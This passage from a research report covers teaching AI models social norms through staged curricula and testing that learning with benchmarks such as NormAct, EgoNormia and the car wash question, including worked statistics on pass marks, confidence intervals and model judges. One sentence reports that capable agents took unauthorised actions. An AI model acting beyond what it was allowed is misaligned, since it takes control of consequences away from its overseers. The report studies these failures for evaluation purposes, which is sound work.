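On average, the systems judged plausible scenes more accurately when nothing hid the object, and they did better with straight movement than with throws. Some handled unfamiliar objects better than others. All called plausible scenes implausible more often than the reverse, and Moore and colleagues found the same bias in every test of object understanding they had run. The bias may have arisen because the systems practised on a narrow range of scenes and treated anything unfamiliar as impossible. A system with this bias that was learning social norms would tend to mistake unfamiliar customs for violations.

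Other results from the programme were mixed. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) compared infants with machines on tests of how people understand one another's actions. They report in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* that the neural networks failed to capture what infants know. DARPA (2022) reported that robots trained only in simulation improved at grasping objects, adapting to obstacles and changing their gait.

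The programme was due to end in 2024. Moore's talk *What Developmental Science brings to the creation of Artificial General Intelligence*, billed as a post-mortem, set out to discuss the weaknesses the programme had exposed in current AI, though the published summary gives no scores. According to the notes to Human Centered's interview with him, *Can AI Take Common Sense from a Baby?*, one such weakness was that generative AI still lacked a baby's ability to generalise to new situations without further training.

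These results don't show whether staged teaching works, because the exam was divided into stages but the lessons may not have been. Gunning left the teams free to build abilities in, have the system learn everything from scratch, or do something in between. Finding out whether staging helps would require comparing staged lessons with the same lessons in shuffled order.

### Help that the teacher withdraws

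A teacher can also keep the task the same and change how much help the learner gets. In *The SocialAI School*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023) built small grid worlds in which an AI agent practises with scripted characters. They wanted to study how an agent can enter an existing culture, whereas most research on groups of agents looks at how a new culture emerges.

The School's choice of skills comes from the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who describes two big steps in children's social development. At about nine months, children begin to share goals with a partner, and at about three years they begin to think in terms of a group and its norms. The School concentrates on skills that prepare for these steps: working out what someone else sees, attending to the same thing, communicating by pointing and then by language, and learning by imitation, which includes taking over a partner's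 role in a joint task.

Kovač and colleagues took the idea of scaffolding from another psychologist, Jerome Bruner. In scaffolding, a parent does most of a task at first, then gradually helps less and expects more of the child.

Scaffolding could matter a lot in reinforcement learning, where a learner that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Suppose an agent can get an apple only by catching a helper's attention, asking for help and then going where the helper points. If it does each of these by chance one time in ten, it gets the apple once in 1,000 attempts. If the helper is already attentive and points without being asked, the agent only has to do the last step, and it succeeds once in ten attempts. After the agent has learned to follow the pointing, the helper can wait to be asked, and later wait for the agent to get its attention too.

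Kovač and colleagues used the School to examine how scaffolding affects learning, whether agents can follow a pointing gesture in new situations, and whether they can swap roles with a partner. They tested agents trained by reinforcement learning, and also language models in a text version of the School. They call these experiments a first step and don't claim that the School is enough to produce a socially competent agent.

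### Running a staged course

A designer who wants to teach norms in stages first has to rank the lessons by difficulty. She could do this by hand, putting norms with few exceptions before norms with many, or widely accepted norms before disputed ones. But what is easy for people may be hard for a model. Few people would expect a model to have trouble judging how appropriate it is to read in church, yet this was one of GPT-4.5's largest errors. The designer could instead test the model on all the lessons and sort them by how often it gets them wrong. This ranking goes out of date as the model learns, so some methods update it during training.

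Next, she trains the model on the easiest group of lessons, tests it on new questions of the same kind, and moves on when it reaches a pass mark. If it fails, she gives it more practice at that level.

A curriculum designer also has to keep the model from forgetting earlier lessons. Each new lesson adjusts the same weights that hold the old ones, so a model can lose an ability it no longer practises. A new lesson about norms can also overwrite an old one by contradicting it. If the first stage shows people being quiet in libraries and the second shows only people shouting because a library is on fire, the model may learn that people shout in libraries. Including some ordinary library scenes in the second stage teaches it that people shout because of the fire.

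If a fixed share of each stage is reserved for old lessons, each old lesson gets less revision as the course goes on. Suppose every stage has 1,000 examples and a fifth are revision. The first stage's lessons get 200 examples during the second stage, but by the tenth stage, nine earlier stages share the 200 revision examples, and each gets about 22. A designer can compensate by testing the old lessons regularly and giving most of the revision to those the system is starting to forget.

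### Setting the pass mark

A short test lets through many learners who haven't reached the standard. Suppose the pass mark is 80% and the test has 20 questions, so that a pass takes 16 correct answers. A learner who is right 70% of the time, independently on each question, passes with probability

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.24,

where k runs from 16 to 20 and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 20. With 100 questions and the same pass mark, the probability is about 0.02.

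| Share of questions the learner gets right in the long run | Passes with 20 questions | Passes with 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 24% | 2% |
| 80% | 63% | 56% |
| 90% | 96% | over 99% |

Retakes make the problem worse. If the learner at 70% takes five different 20-question tests without improving at all, it has a 74% chance of passing at least one. With 100-question tests, the chance is 8%. The coloured-grid benchmark BabyTheorist avoids the problem by setting 10,000 puzzles per level. That is practical when a program checks the answers, but not when people have to judge tact. A designer with few questions can require two passes in a row or a higher score, though a higher score holds back more learners who are ready.

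A model can pass a long test without learning when a norm applies if too many of the questions have the same answer. Suppose 80 of 100 library scenes call for quiet and 20 are emergencies. A model that whispers in every scene scores 80% and passes, although it would whisper during a fire. The emergency scenes therefore need a separate pass mark.

The form of the test matters too. If the next stage requires a model to act on a norm, testing whether it can recognise violations isn't enough. Moore and colleagues describe a gap between what children recognise and how they act. Babies seem surprised when a falling object passes through an obstacle, but two-year-olds who have to reach for a falling object reach for where it would have landed without the obstacle.

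### Sorting text for small language models

Controlled evidence on the order of training data comes largely from BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023. Entrants train language models on no more than 10 million or 100 million words, because a child needs at most about 100 million to master a language. With so little text, any gain from better teaching should be easier to see, and training takes little enough compute that many orders can be compared.

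Entrants have sorted the text by sentence length, vocabulary variety and grammatical complexity. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) report that orders designed by people have brought no consistent improvement, but orders derived from the model's own learning have had substantial effects.

Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, tested an order of the second kind. They first trained a model on the text in random order for ten passes, saving a copy after each. During training, every document pushes the model's weights in some direction. For each saved copy, they calculated how closely each document's push aligned with the average push of all the documents. They call this measure influence, and it is higher for typical documents than for unusual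 ones. They then trained new models on the same text, sorted by influence.

The table compares random order with one of the best sorted orders, which goes from low to high influence and gives extra weight to documents that stay influential for longer. Scores are averages across several language tests. Llama networks predict the next word, while RoBERTa networks fill in missing words.

| Training text | Llama, random | Llama, sorted | RoBERTa, random | RoBERTa, sorted |
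|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM's 10 million words | 54.1% | 55.4% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Equal amounts from each type of source | 53.6% | 56.6% | 51.2% | 59.2% |
| The same, in documents of equal length | 52.3% | 52.7% | 49.2% | 53.2% |

Sorted order beat random order in all six comparisons, but the gains for Llama were small. RoBERTa gained more, partly because it did so badly when trained in random order. Schoenegger and colleagues trained only one model of each type for each combination of text and order. Two random orders might differ by a point or two, so the smallest gains could be chance.

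The results don't support starting with the easy material. Sorting from high to low influence worked about as well as sorting from low to high, and neither order was consistently better. However, influence may not measure difficulty.

The hand-made order started with speech to children and ended with books and other written English. It raised RoBERTa's score on the first collection by 11.8 points, more than the sorted order in the table did, but overall it did worse than orders that went through the whole collection on every pass. Two orders that sorted by influence but never returned to earlier material also did worse, and the worse of the two lowered Llama's score by 3 to 5 points. This may be because the models forgot earlier material, though they also saw less variety at each stage. An order that alternated between typical and unusual documents gave clear gains in three of six cases.

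Easy-first orders may add so little because a model can learn in that order even from shuffled text. A model that goes through the text ten times in random order keeps seeing simple sentences, and it can learn from those first and from the harder ones on later passes. A child hears most sentences only once, so a teacher who moves on too fast may not get another chance.

### Separate stages or a mixture

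In the first experiment, the curriculum covered the whole text, but Capone, Bondielli and Lenci (2025), in *CLASS-IT*, used one only for fine-tuning. They trained two small models, with 100 million and 140 million weights, on about 91 million words. Then they fine-tuned them on two kinds of exchange: telephone conversations, and questions and answers that another model had written from a simplified version of Wikipedia. They fine-tuned some versions on both kinds shuffled together and others on one kind after the other, in either order.

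The researchers combined the scores by measuring how far each model was above or below the average on each task. On tasks where the models received some further training, the shuffled version of the larger model had the highest median. The two staged versions had medians very close to it and more even scores, and they were the only models above average on every task. On tasks without further training, fine-tuning of any kind brought no clear benefit over the original models. Across both sets of tasks, the staged versions did consistently better than the shuffled ones.

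The order of the stages seemed to matter less. Conversation followed by questions did slightly better than the reverse, but Capone and colleagues warn that this may be because the question set was much larger. The benefit may therefore have come from keeping two different kinds of exercise apart rather than from putting the easier one first. The differences were small, and a score relative to the average also depends on which other models are compared.

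### Learning from dialogue and reward

Children learn to talk in conversation, so Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a model only on conversation in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*. The model had 135 million parameters and learned from 10 million words of conversation between children and their caregivers, in groups of three turns.

The researchers then tried two kinds of further training. In the first, each example paired a parent's remark with a suitable reply and a random one, and training made the suitable reply more likely than the random one. The suitable replies came either from real children or from a larger language model imitating a child. The second was reinforcement learning, with four rewards: the words a reply shared with a reference answer, its similarity in meaning to that answer, a rating from a language model, and the probability the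 larger model assigned to the reply.

The table gives scores in per cent, and one column shows the range across the four rewards. The competition's baseline model had trained on a wider variety of text.

| Test | Dialogue only | Then pairs with real replies | Then pairs with imitated replies | Then rewards | Competition baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 56.1 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 55.1–56.4 | 72.2 |
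| Everyday knowledge (EWoK) | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 | 49.6–50.8 | 51.9 |
| Keeping track of things in a story | 30.7 | 32.7 | 31.3 | 16.2–36.0 | 28.1 |
| Recognising a child's real reply | 64.3 | 68.4 | 64.9 | 60.6–63.7 | 58.1 |

Training on dialogue made the model better than the baseline at recognising a suitable reply but much worse at grammar. Training on pairs with real replies added four points to the score for recognising suitable replies, the skill it practised. All four rewards lowered that score slightly, although they were meant to encourage suitable replies. Padovani and colleagues suggest that comparing each reply with a single reference answer may have been misleading, since a child can answer a question in many good ways. Training with the model judge's ratings also became unstable, so they had to use a copy of the model saved before the end of the first pass.

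This experiment changed the kind of lesson but didn't vary the order. The researchers note that children alternate between phases of imitating their parents and trying things out, and that a reward could change over time in the same way. They haven't tested such a schedule.

### Staging lessons about norms

None of these three experiments taught a social norm. They mostly tested grammar, word forms and reading comprehension. EWoK covers everyday knowledge, but the dialogue models scored at about chance on it regardless of their training. Models this small may have too little knowledge of the world to show whether the order of lessons affects common sense.

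Large models already know most familiar norms, so they would pass the early stages without learning anything. A designer could use each stage's test to skip the stages a model doesn't need, as BabyTheorist does.

An experiment on order could use the library, hospital and football scenes from the start of this report. One group of models would train on the ordinary scenes first and the exceptions later, a second group would do the reverse, and a third would get the scenes in shuffled order. All three groups would see the same scenes the same number of times. The experiment should include the reverse order because Schoenegger and colleagues found that sorting in either direction could help. Each group needs several models, since a difference between orders means little unless it is larger than the difference between two shuffled runs. The test scenes should come from places that none of the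 lessons mentioned, such as a theatre or a courtroom, with and without a fire.

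## Testing what has been learned

A badly chosen test can make an experiment like this one misleading. A model may score well because it has seen the questions before, or because it can state a norm that it doesn't follow. By 2026, leading models did nearly as well as people on most of the older question sets about everyday life. But when *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave three such models ordinary tasks without mentioning the norms involved, the models' plans respected those norms only about a quarter of the time.

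### Planning a test

If a company claims that a course has taught its assistant good manners, a tester first has to find out which ability the company means, because each ability needs a different test.

| Claim | What the tester does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system knows a norm | Asks about it directly | Social IQa, EgoNormia |
| It applies the norm unprompted | Sets a task in which the norm matters, without mentioning it | NormAct |
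| It can learn a new norm | Puts it in a group with an unfamiliar rule | NormGym |

A static test, which is a fixed set of questions, is enough to check what a system knows. Checking whether it can learn a new norm requires an interactive test, because the system has to see how others react to what it does. Either kind of test can check whether a system applies a norm without being prompted. In NormAct, the model writes its whole plan in advance, so it can't see anyone's reaction partway through.

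The company should also describe the ability narrowly, with a claim that a tester can check, such as "The assistant keeps its voice down in simulated libraries." Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) reports on a workshop where researchers discussed the jingle fallacy, the mistake of treating two things as the same because they share a name. A ten-year-old and a language model may both pass a test of "common sense" by different means and then fail in different situations.

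To test whether the learning transfers, the tester leaves some norms out of the course. Testing with new scenes alone isn't enough, because a model that has practised queueing at a bakery already knows the norm it needs at a bus stop. An everyday norm left out of the course shows whether the course improved the model's use of knowledge it already had. To test the model's ability to learn, the tester needs an invented norm, such as the compulsory "gramblix".

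The tester then compares the trained system with the untrained one. For example, the assistant's rate of following the norms it was taught might rise from 50% of tasks before the course to 75% after, and its rate for the held-out norms from 50% to 55%. Only the five-point gain on the held-out norms is evidence of transfer. If another copy of the model reaches 54% on those norms after the same amount of unrelated training, the lessons may have added only one point.

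Overall scores can also hide losses. As Wu and colleagues point out, the change in a score equals the share of items that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong. A gain of ten percentage points could mean that the course corrected 10% of the answers and spoiled none, or that it corrected 25% and spoiled 15%. The tester should read the spoiled answers, since they may all be of one kind, such as the library fires.

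Finally, people should take the same test. The spread of their scores is more informative than the average, because people differ in tact. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) gave detective puzzles to people and models and reported where each model would rank among the people. During nine months of 2025, models rose from the bottom quarter to roughly the top 5%.

### Questions about everyday situations

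Leelawat and Griffin describe Social IQa as a set of 38,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. The questions cover what people want, need and feel, why they act, and what happens as a result. For example, a model might be told that Sam has spilled coffee on a colleague's notes and have to choose what Sam will want to do next. This tests recognition, because the right answer is among the options and the question draws attention to the social problem.

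Tang notes that the best models now nearly match human performance on most established common-sense benchmarks. Researchers call a test saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates good systems from better ones. The maximum is often below 100%, because answer keys contain mistakes. If 4% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model with perfect judgement scores 96%, and one that scores 98% has probably learned some of the mistakes. A saturated test can still show when training has damaged an ability, but it can't show much improvement.

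NormBank is a collection of about 150,000 norms for particular situations. It is a reference work rather than an exam, so it has no leaderboard. A tester can write recognition questions from its entries or let a system look them up during a task. Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro five retrieved entries for each task, and its compliance with unstated norms rose only from 21.6% to 24.5%. They didn't independently check whether the entries were relevant, so the small gain may be due to poor search results rather than to the collection itself.

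*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) makes recognition harder by using video. It has 1,077 clips filmed from the point of view of someone in the scene, and 1,853 questions about what that person should do next. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, so the wish to help conflicts with the need to stay on firm ground. The model chooses the most appropriate of five actions and the best justification for it, and also marks every action that would be sensible.

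People got both the action and the justification right 92.4% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 53.7%, and most models scored below 40%. When the researchers examined the models' reasoning on 100 tasks, they traced more than 70% of the errors to judgements about norms and less than 25% to misreading the scene.

These scores date from 2025 and are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The gap between people and models also comes partly from how the researchers chose the questions. They discarded any that a language model could answer without the video. This removed questions that are easy for models but kept those that are easy only for people. The filter did serve its purpose, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 22.1% without the video, less than it would have scored by always choosing the same option.

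### The car wash question

The best-known test of everyday judgement in 2026 is a single question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models through one service, put the question to 53 models. Each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning, with no other instructions. Eleven chose "drive", the correct answer. Opper then asked every model ten more times, and only five were right every time.

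The first answer from one of the eleven, Perplexity's Sonar, was that driving 50 metres is greener than walking, because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In all ten repeats it gave the same argument but concluded that the user should walk. The first answer was correct, but its reasoning was unrelated to where the car was.

GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten. Wunderlich says that it fails 30% of the time, but ten answers can't establish a rate that precisely. If a model's true rate of correct answers is p, then in about 95% of experiments with n independent answers, the observed share falls within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p. The true rates compatible with seven out of ten are therefore those for which

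|0.7 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/10).

At p = 0.40, the left side is 0.30 and the right side is 0.304, so 40% just qualifies. At p = 0.89, the two sides are 0.19 and 0.194, so 89% also just qualifies. GPT-5's true accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 89%. The table shows the same calculation for other results.

| Correct answers | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
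| 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 78% |
| 7,150 of 10,000 | 70.6% to 72.4% |

So the 33 models that scored zero in the repeats may still be able to give the right answer, as Sonar, one of the 33, had already done once. A perfect ten doesn't prove that a model is reliable, either. A model that is right 80% of the time gets ten in a row about once in nine attempts, and with 53 models in the test, some will be lucky.

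The last row of the table is the human baseline. Opper had a survey firm, Rapidata, put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% of them chose to drive. With a sample this large, the percentage is precise but still hard to interpret. Wunderlich describes the participants as having two buttons and no time to think. Random guessers would be right about half the time, so in the extreme case all of the wrong answers (28.5%) could have come from 57% of participants guessing. In *The Model Says Walk*, trained and paid raters picked the right action in 96.5% of their judgements on questions of the same general type.

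Some people blamed the question instead of the models. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes one who called it "stupid and unclear". The objection has some merit, because people don't usually ask questions with obvious answers, so a cooperative listener may look for a reading in which walking makes sense, such as one where the car is already there. But most of the wrong answers in Opper's test didn't mention such a reading. Their reasons were that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Claude Opus 4.5 advised the user to walk to the car wash and then drive the car through it.

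A model that finds the question unclear could ask where the car is. Two IBM scientists told the company's magazine that users would soon tire of an assistant that kept asking what they meant. That is probably true of most questions, though here the model could have answered "drive, unless the car is already there" instead of asking.

### Questions in pairs

A tester can largely avoid the objection by using questions that people understand in the same way. For its 100 pairs, *The Model Says Walk* (Li et al.) kept a scenario only if at least four of five raters agreed on the action in each version. Two other people had to agree that only the intended fact had changed between versions. In one pair, for example, a couch becomes a lamp, which a person can carry without a vehicle.

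They score the pair as a whole. Let P₁ be how often a model chooses the more cautious action, such as driving, when the hidden requirement applies, and P₀ how often it chooses that action when the requirement doesn't apply. Then

selectivity = P₁ − P₀, and balanced score = (1 + selectivity) / 2.

A model that always answers "drive" has a selectivity of 0 and a balanced score of 50%, the same as a coin toss. The table shows results for five of the ten models as of July 2026. Its last column covers only scenarios like the car wash, in which an object has to be at the destination.

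| | Cautious when needed | Cautious when not needed | Balanced score | Right when an object must be there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 91.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 90.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 80.5% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 70.5% | 28% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 93.3% | not given |

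By the summer, some models could answer most questions of the car-wash type and others couldn't. GPT-5.4 got every other type right when the requirement applied, but missed more than half of the car-wash questions. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, the ten models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average. The scores in the human row are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to select the scenarios.

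They also tested how distance affects the answers of seven open models. They moved the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres away and measured the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" directly, without having the models write an answer. Distance shouldn't matter, since the car has to get there anyway. But in all seven models the preference for walking fell with distance, along nearly the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop. The need for the car only shifted the whole curve towards driving. Six models favoured walking at 100 metres and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

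The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving at every distance. Its curve had the same shape as the others, but it started with a weaker preference for walking, so the shift was enough to make it favour driving. In Opper's test, which required written reasoning, the same model was right once in ten attempts. A tester should therefore use the form of answer that users will see, and be wary of comparing scores from different procedures.

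Testing on pairs also changes how well remedies appear to work. Wu and colleagues found that a short instruction to check first whether a task was feasible substantially raised the share of impossible requests that models declined. However, all of their requests are impossible, so an instruction that made a model decline everything would get a perfect score. Li and colleagues tried three similar instructions on four models and scored them on pairs. Only one of the twelve combinations produced a gain distinguishable from chance, of about four points of selectivity. They also tried a fourth instruction, which was to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. With DeepSeek R1, it raised unnecessary caution by 31 points and left performance on the original questions almost unchanged.

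### Small changes and leaked questions

A tester can also change details that shouldn't affect a problem's difficulty. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses a problem about a girl called Alice, who has some brothers and M sisters. The question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister.

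The researchers made four versions of the problem that differ only in the numbers, all seven or less, and gave each one to every model at least 30 times. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another. The pattern held whether the researchers told the models to think carefully, gave no such advice, or allowed only a number as the answer. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did better on average, but their results still varied widely between versions.

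To rule out simpler explanations, Nezhurina and colleagues asked easier questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are. The models answered these reliably across all the numbers, so they could read the text, add, and count Alice as a girl. The scenes without screens in the infant-milestone tests are the same kind of control.

These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may solve the problem easily, but the method also applies to norms. A tester can change the name of the library, the visitor's age or the title of the book and check whether the model's verdict on shouting stays the same. The average score across versions isn't enough, because a model that always fails the same two of four versions and a model that fails every version half the time both score 50%. A developer can predict failures from the wording only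 for the first model.

Variations also help detect contamination, which occurs when test questions or close copies get into a model's training data. Nezhurina and colleagues showed how much this can distort a score by fine-tuning a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the Alice problem. The model's results on all the variations rose from near zero to strong. They also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on versions of the problem from before and after the model's release, and took the difference as evidence that the older versions may have leaked.

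The car wash question is an obvious candidate for memorisation. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, told the company's magazine that people could no longer reproduce the failure at home because the question was on Reddit and models had learned it. She offered no measurements, and Li and colleagues still found many failures on related questions in July. A model that had memorised the car wash question without learning the general requirement would answer it correctly but get the tyre question wrong, so developers should use the tyre question to test whether a fix is real.

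Contamination is harder to define for norms than for puzzles. A model is supposed to have read about how people behave in places like libraries, but it shouldn't have seen the test scene with the approved answer attached. Testers can write new scenes after training ends, or keep some of them private. Releasing scenes publicly lets others check the work, but the scenes are then likely to end up in later training data.

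### Noticing without being asked

NormAct measures whether a model follows unstated norms. In each of its 550 scenarios, the model receives a first-person picture of a simulated place, an ordinary goal and a list of possible actions, and writes a plan. The model can reach the goal in an acceptable or an unacceptable way, for example by using the crosswalk or by cutting across traffic. The eleven kinds of task also include waiting in a queue, staying out of private rooms and turning off taps.

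GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro together reached the goal in 67.4% of trials, respected the norm in 24.7% and did both in 20.3%. Compliance rose to 43.9% when Zhao and colleagues named a broad category, such as traffic rules, and to 63.8% when they stated the rule itself.

The last figure doesn't prove that the models already knew the rules, because the researchers had just stated them. Naming the category is a fairer reminder, since the model still has to supply the rule. Zhao and colleagues tried further kinds of help on Gemini 3 Pro.

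| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Reached the goal | Respected the norm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Category of norm | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| The rule itself | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |
| Description of the relevant objects and positions | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Five entries from NormBank | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Hint written by a small trained model | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

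Describing the relevant facts without naming a norm helped nearly as much as stating the rule. Gemini had evidently learned many of these norms but failed to pick out the facts that made them relevant. Still, a person had chosen which facts to describe, and mentioning a crosswalk hints that it matters.

The bottom row comes closest to showing the effect of teaching. The researchers fine-tuned a model with only 2 billion weights on separate pictures, each paired with a text about the visible evidence and the norm it called for. Hints from this model then more than doubled Gemini's compliance. A curriculum for applying norms might likewise do well to teach what to look for in a scene rather than more rules.

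For two kinds of task, washing used dishes and returning shared objects, none of the three models complied once without help. This may be partly due to the test's design, since a person told only the immediate goal might also leave the washing-up out of a written plan but still do it later. The researchers confirmed that every scenario has an acceptable solution, but that doesn't show how many people would write it down unprompted.

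Stating the rule also raised the share of trials in which a model sacrificed the goal to the norm, or the norm to the goal, from 6.8% without help to 21.9%. A tester who counted only compliance would reward a model for following the norm even when it failed at the goal, as when a robot respects the queue but never buys anything.

A model may notice a problem and still ignore it, as GLM-5.1 often did with the impossible requests. Wu and colleagues report that it complied 86.2% of the time after noticing the problem, but that percentage excludes the answers in which it noticed and declined. GLM-5.1 noticed and declined in 27.1% of all its answers, and noticed and complied in 44%. Counting both kinds, it complied 62% of the time. The same calculation lowers the figure for Claude Opus 4.7 from 53.1% to 20%. The best models do sometimes comply after noticing a problem, but much less often than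 the published index suggests.

In the car wash trials in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, seven of the 20 answers to one of the long prompts mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of those recommended driving. Four others recommended driving without mentioning this.

Such failures are harmless in a simulated kitchen, but in August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that capable agents had taken unauthorised actions.

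### Model judges

A program can check whether a plan includes the crosswalk, but people need to judge whether an apology sounds grudging, or a model can do it when there are too many apologies for people to read. Model judges can agree very closely when questions have definite answers. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro graded its own answers to 1,116 science questions and marked 504 correct. GPT-5.5 graded the same answers and disagreed on only one, marking 505 correct.

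Agreement between model judges and people varies more on social norms. In NormAct, a model judge scored what the planners said in four kinds of task, and a human annotator agreed with it on 238 of 240 outputs. But in SOTOPIA, GPT-4's scores for breaking social rules correlated only weakly with people's. In NormGym, Li and colleagues used a model judge for 70,000 verdicts about the models' beliefs and collected 300 human ratings to check it.

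The judge's instructions can matter more than the choice of judge. A judge told to look for a particular requirement may well mark down answers that rightly ignore it. *The Model Says Walk* tested GPT-5.4 as a judge on 480 answers whose correctness was already known. GPT-5.4 made no mistakes when it saw only the question, the correct answer and the response. When it also saw a note about the hidden requirement that the scenario was designed to test, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in the versions where that requirement no longer applied.

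High agreement with people can be misleading when violations are rare. If 2% of an assistant's remarks are rude, a judge that never finds anything rude agrees with a perfect human rater 98% of the time. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa for this reason. It is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

and for the judge that never objects it is 0. Kappa was 0.79 for a judge that Li and colleagues used in an earlier set of car-wash-like questions, where two people agreed with its verdicts 89.7% of the time on average.

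Even a fairly good judge can hide a large improvement. Suppose it catches 90% of rude remarks and wrongly objects to 10% of polite ones. Before a course, 6% of the assistant's remarks are rude, and the judge objects to 0.06 × 0.9 + 0.94 × 0.1 = 14.8% of them all. After the course, 2% are rude, and it objects to 11.6%. Rudeness has fallen by two thirds, but the judge's count has fallen by only about a fifth. If the tester knows both error rates, the true rate is

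(share objected to − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate),

which here gives (0.116 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 2%. The tester can estimate the two rates by having people mark a sample of the acceptable remarks and a separate sample of the rude ones.

### A checklist

Before accepting that a system has learned a norm, a tester can go through these points:

- Say which ability is in question, and in what situations.
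- Leave the norm out of the instructions when testing whether the system applies it unprompted.
- Keep whole norms out of training, and write fresh scenes for the test.
- Match each case where the norm applies with one where it doesn't.
- Score the task and the norm together.
- Run the untrained system, and one with the same amount of other training.
- Give people the same task, and report who they were and how much time they had.
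- Repeat each question until the uncertainty is smaller than the difference claimed.
- Check a model judge against people on acceptable and unacceptable conduct separately.
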